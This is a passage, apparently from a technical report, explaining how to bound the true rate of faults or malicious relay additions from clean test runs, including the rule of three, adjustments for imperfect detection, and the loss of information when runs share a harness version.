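So a true rate of about 1 percent is still possible. When a check finds no discrepancies, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 runs. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from relays and calculated an upper limit of 0.09 percent, but they warn that their screening could have missed some additions.

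The limit of 1 percent applies only to faults that the checks always detect. If they catch half of the faults of some type, the limit for that type is about 2 percent, and if they catch a fifth, it is about 5 percent. For a fault that they never catch, 300 clean runs set no limit.

The runs also have to be independent, and runs that share a harness version often aren't, because one bug can affect them all. If the 300 runs come from 30 versions with ten runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same version is 0.5, they carry about as much information as this many independent runs:

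300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 55

The upper limit then rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. For the same total number of runs, taking a few from each of many harnesses and versions is therefore better than taking hundreds from one.
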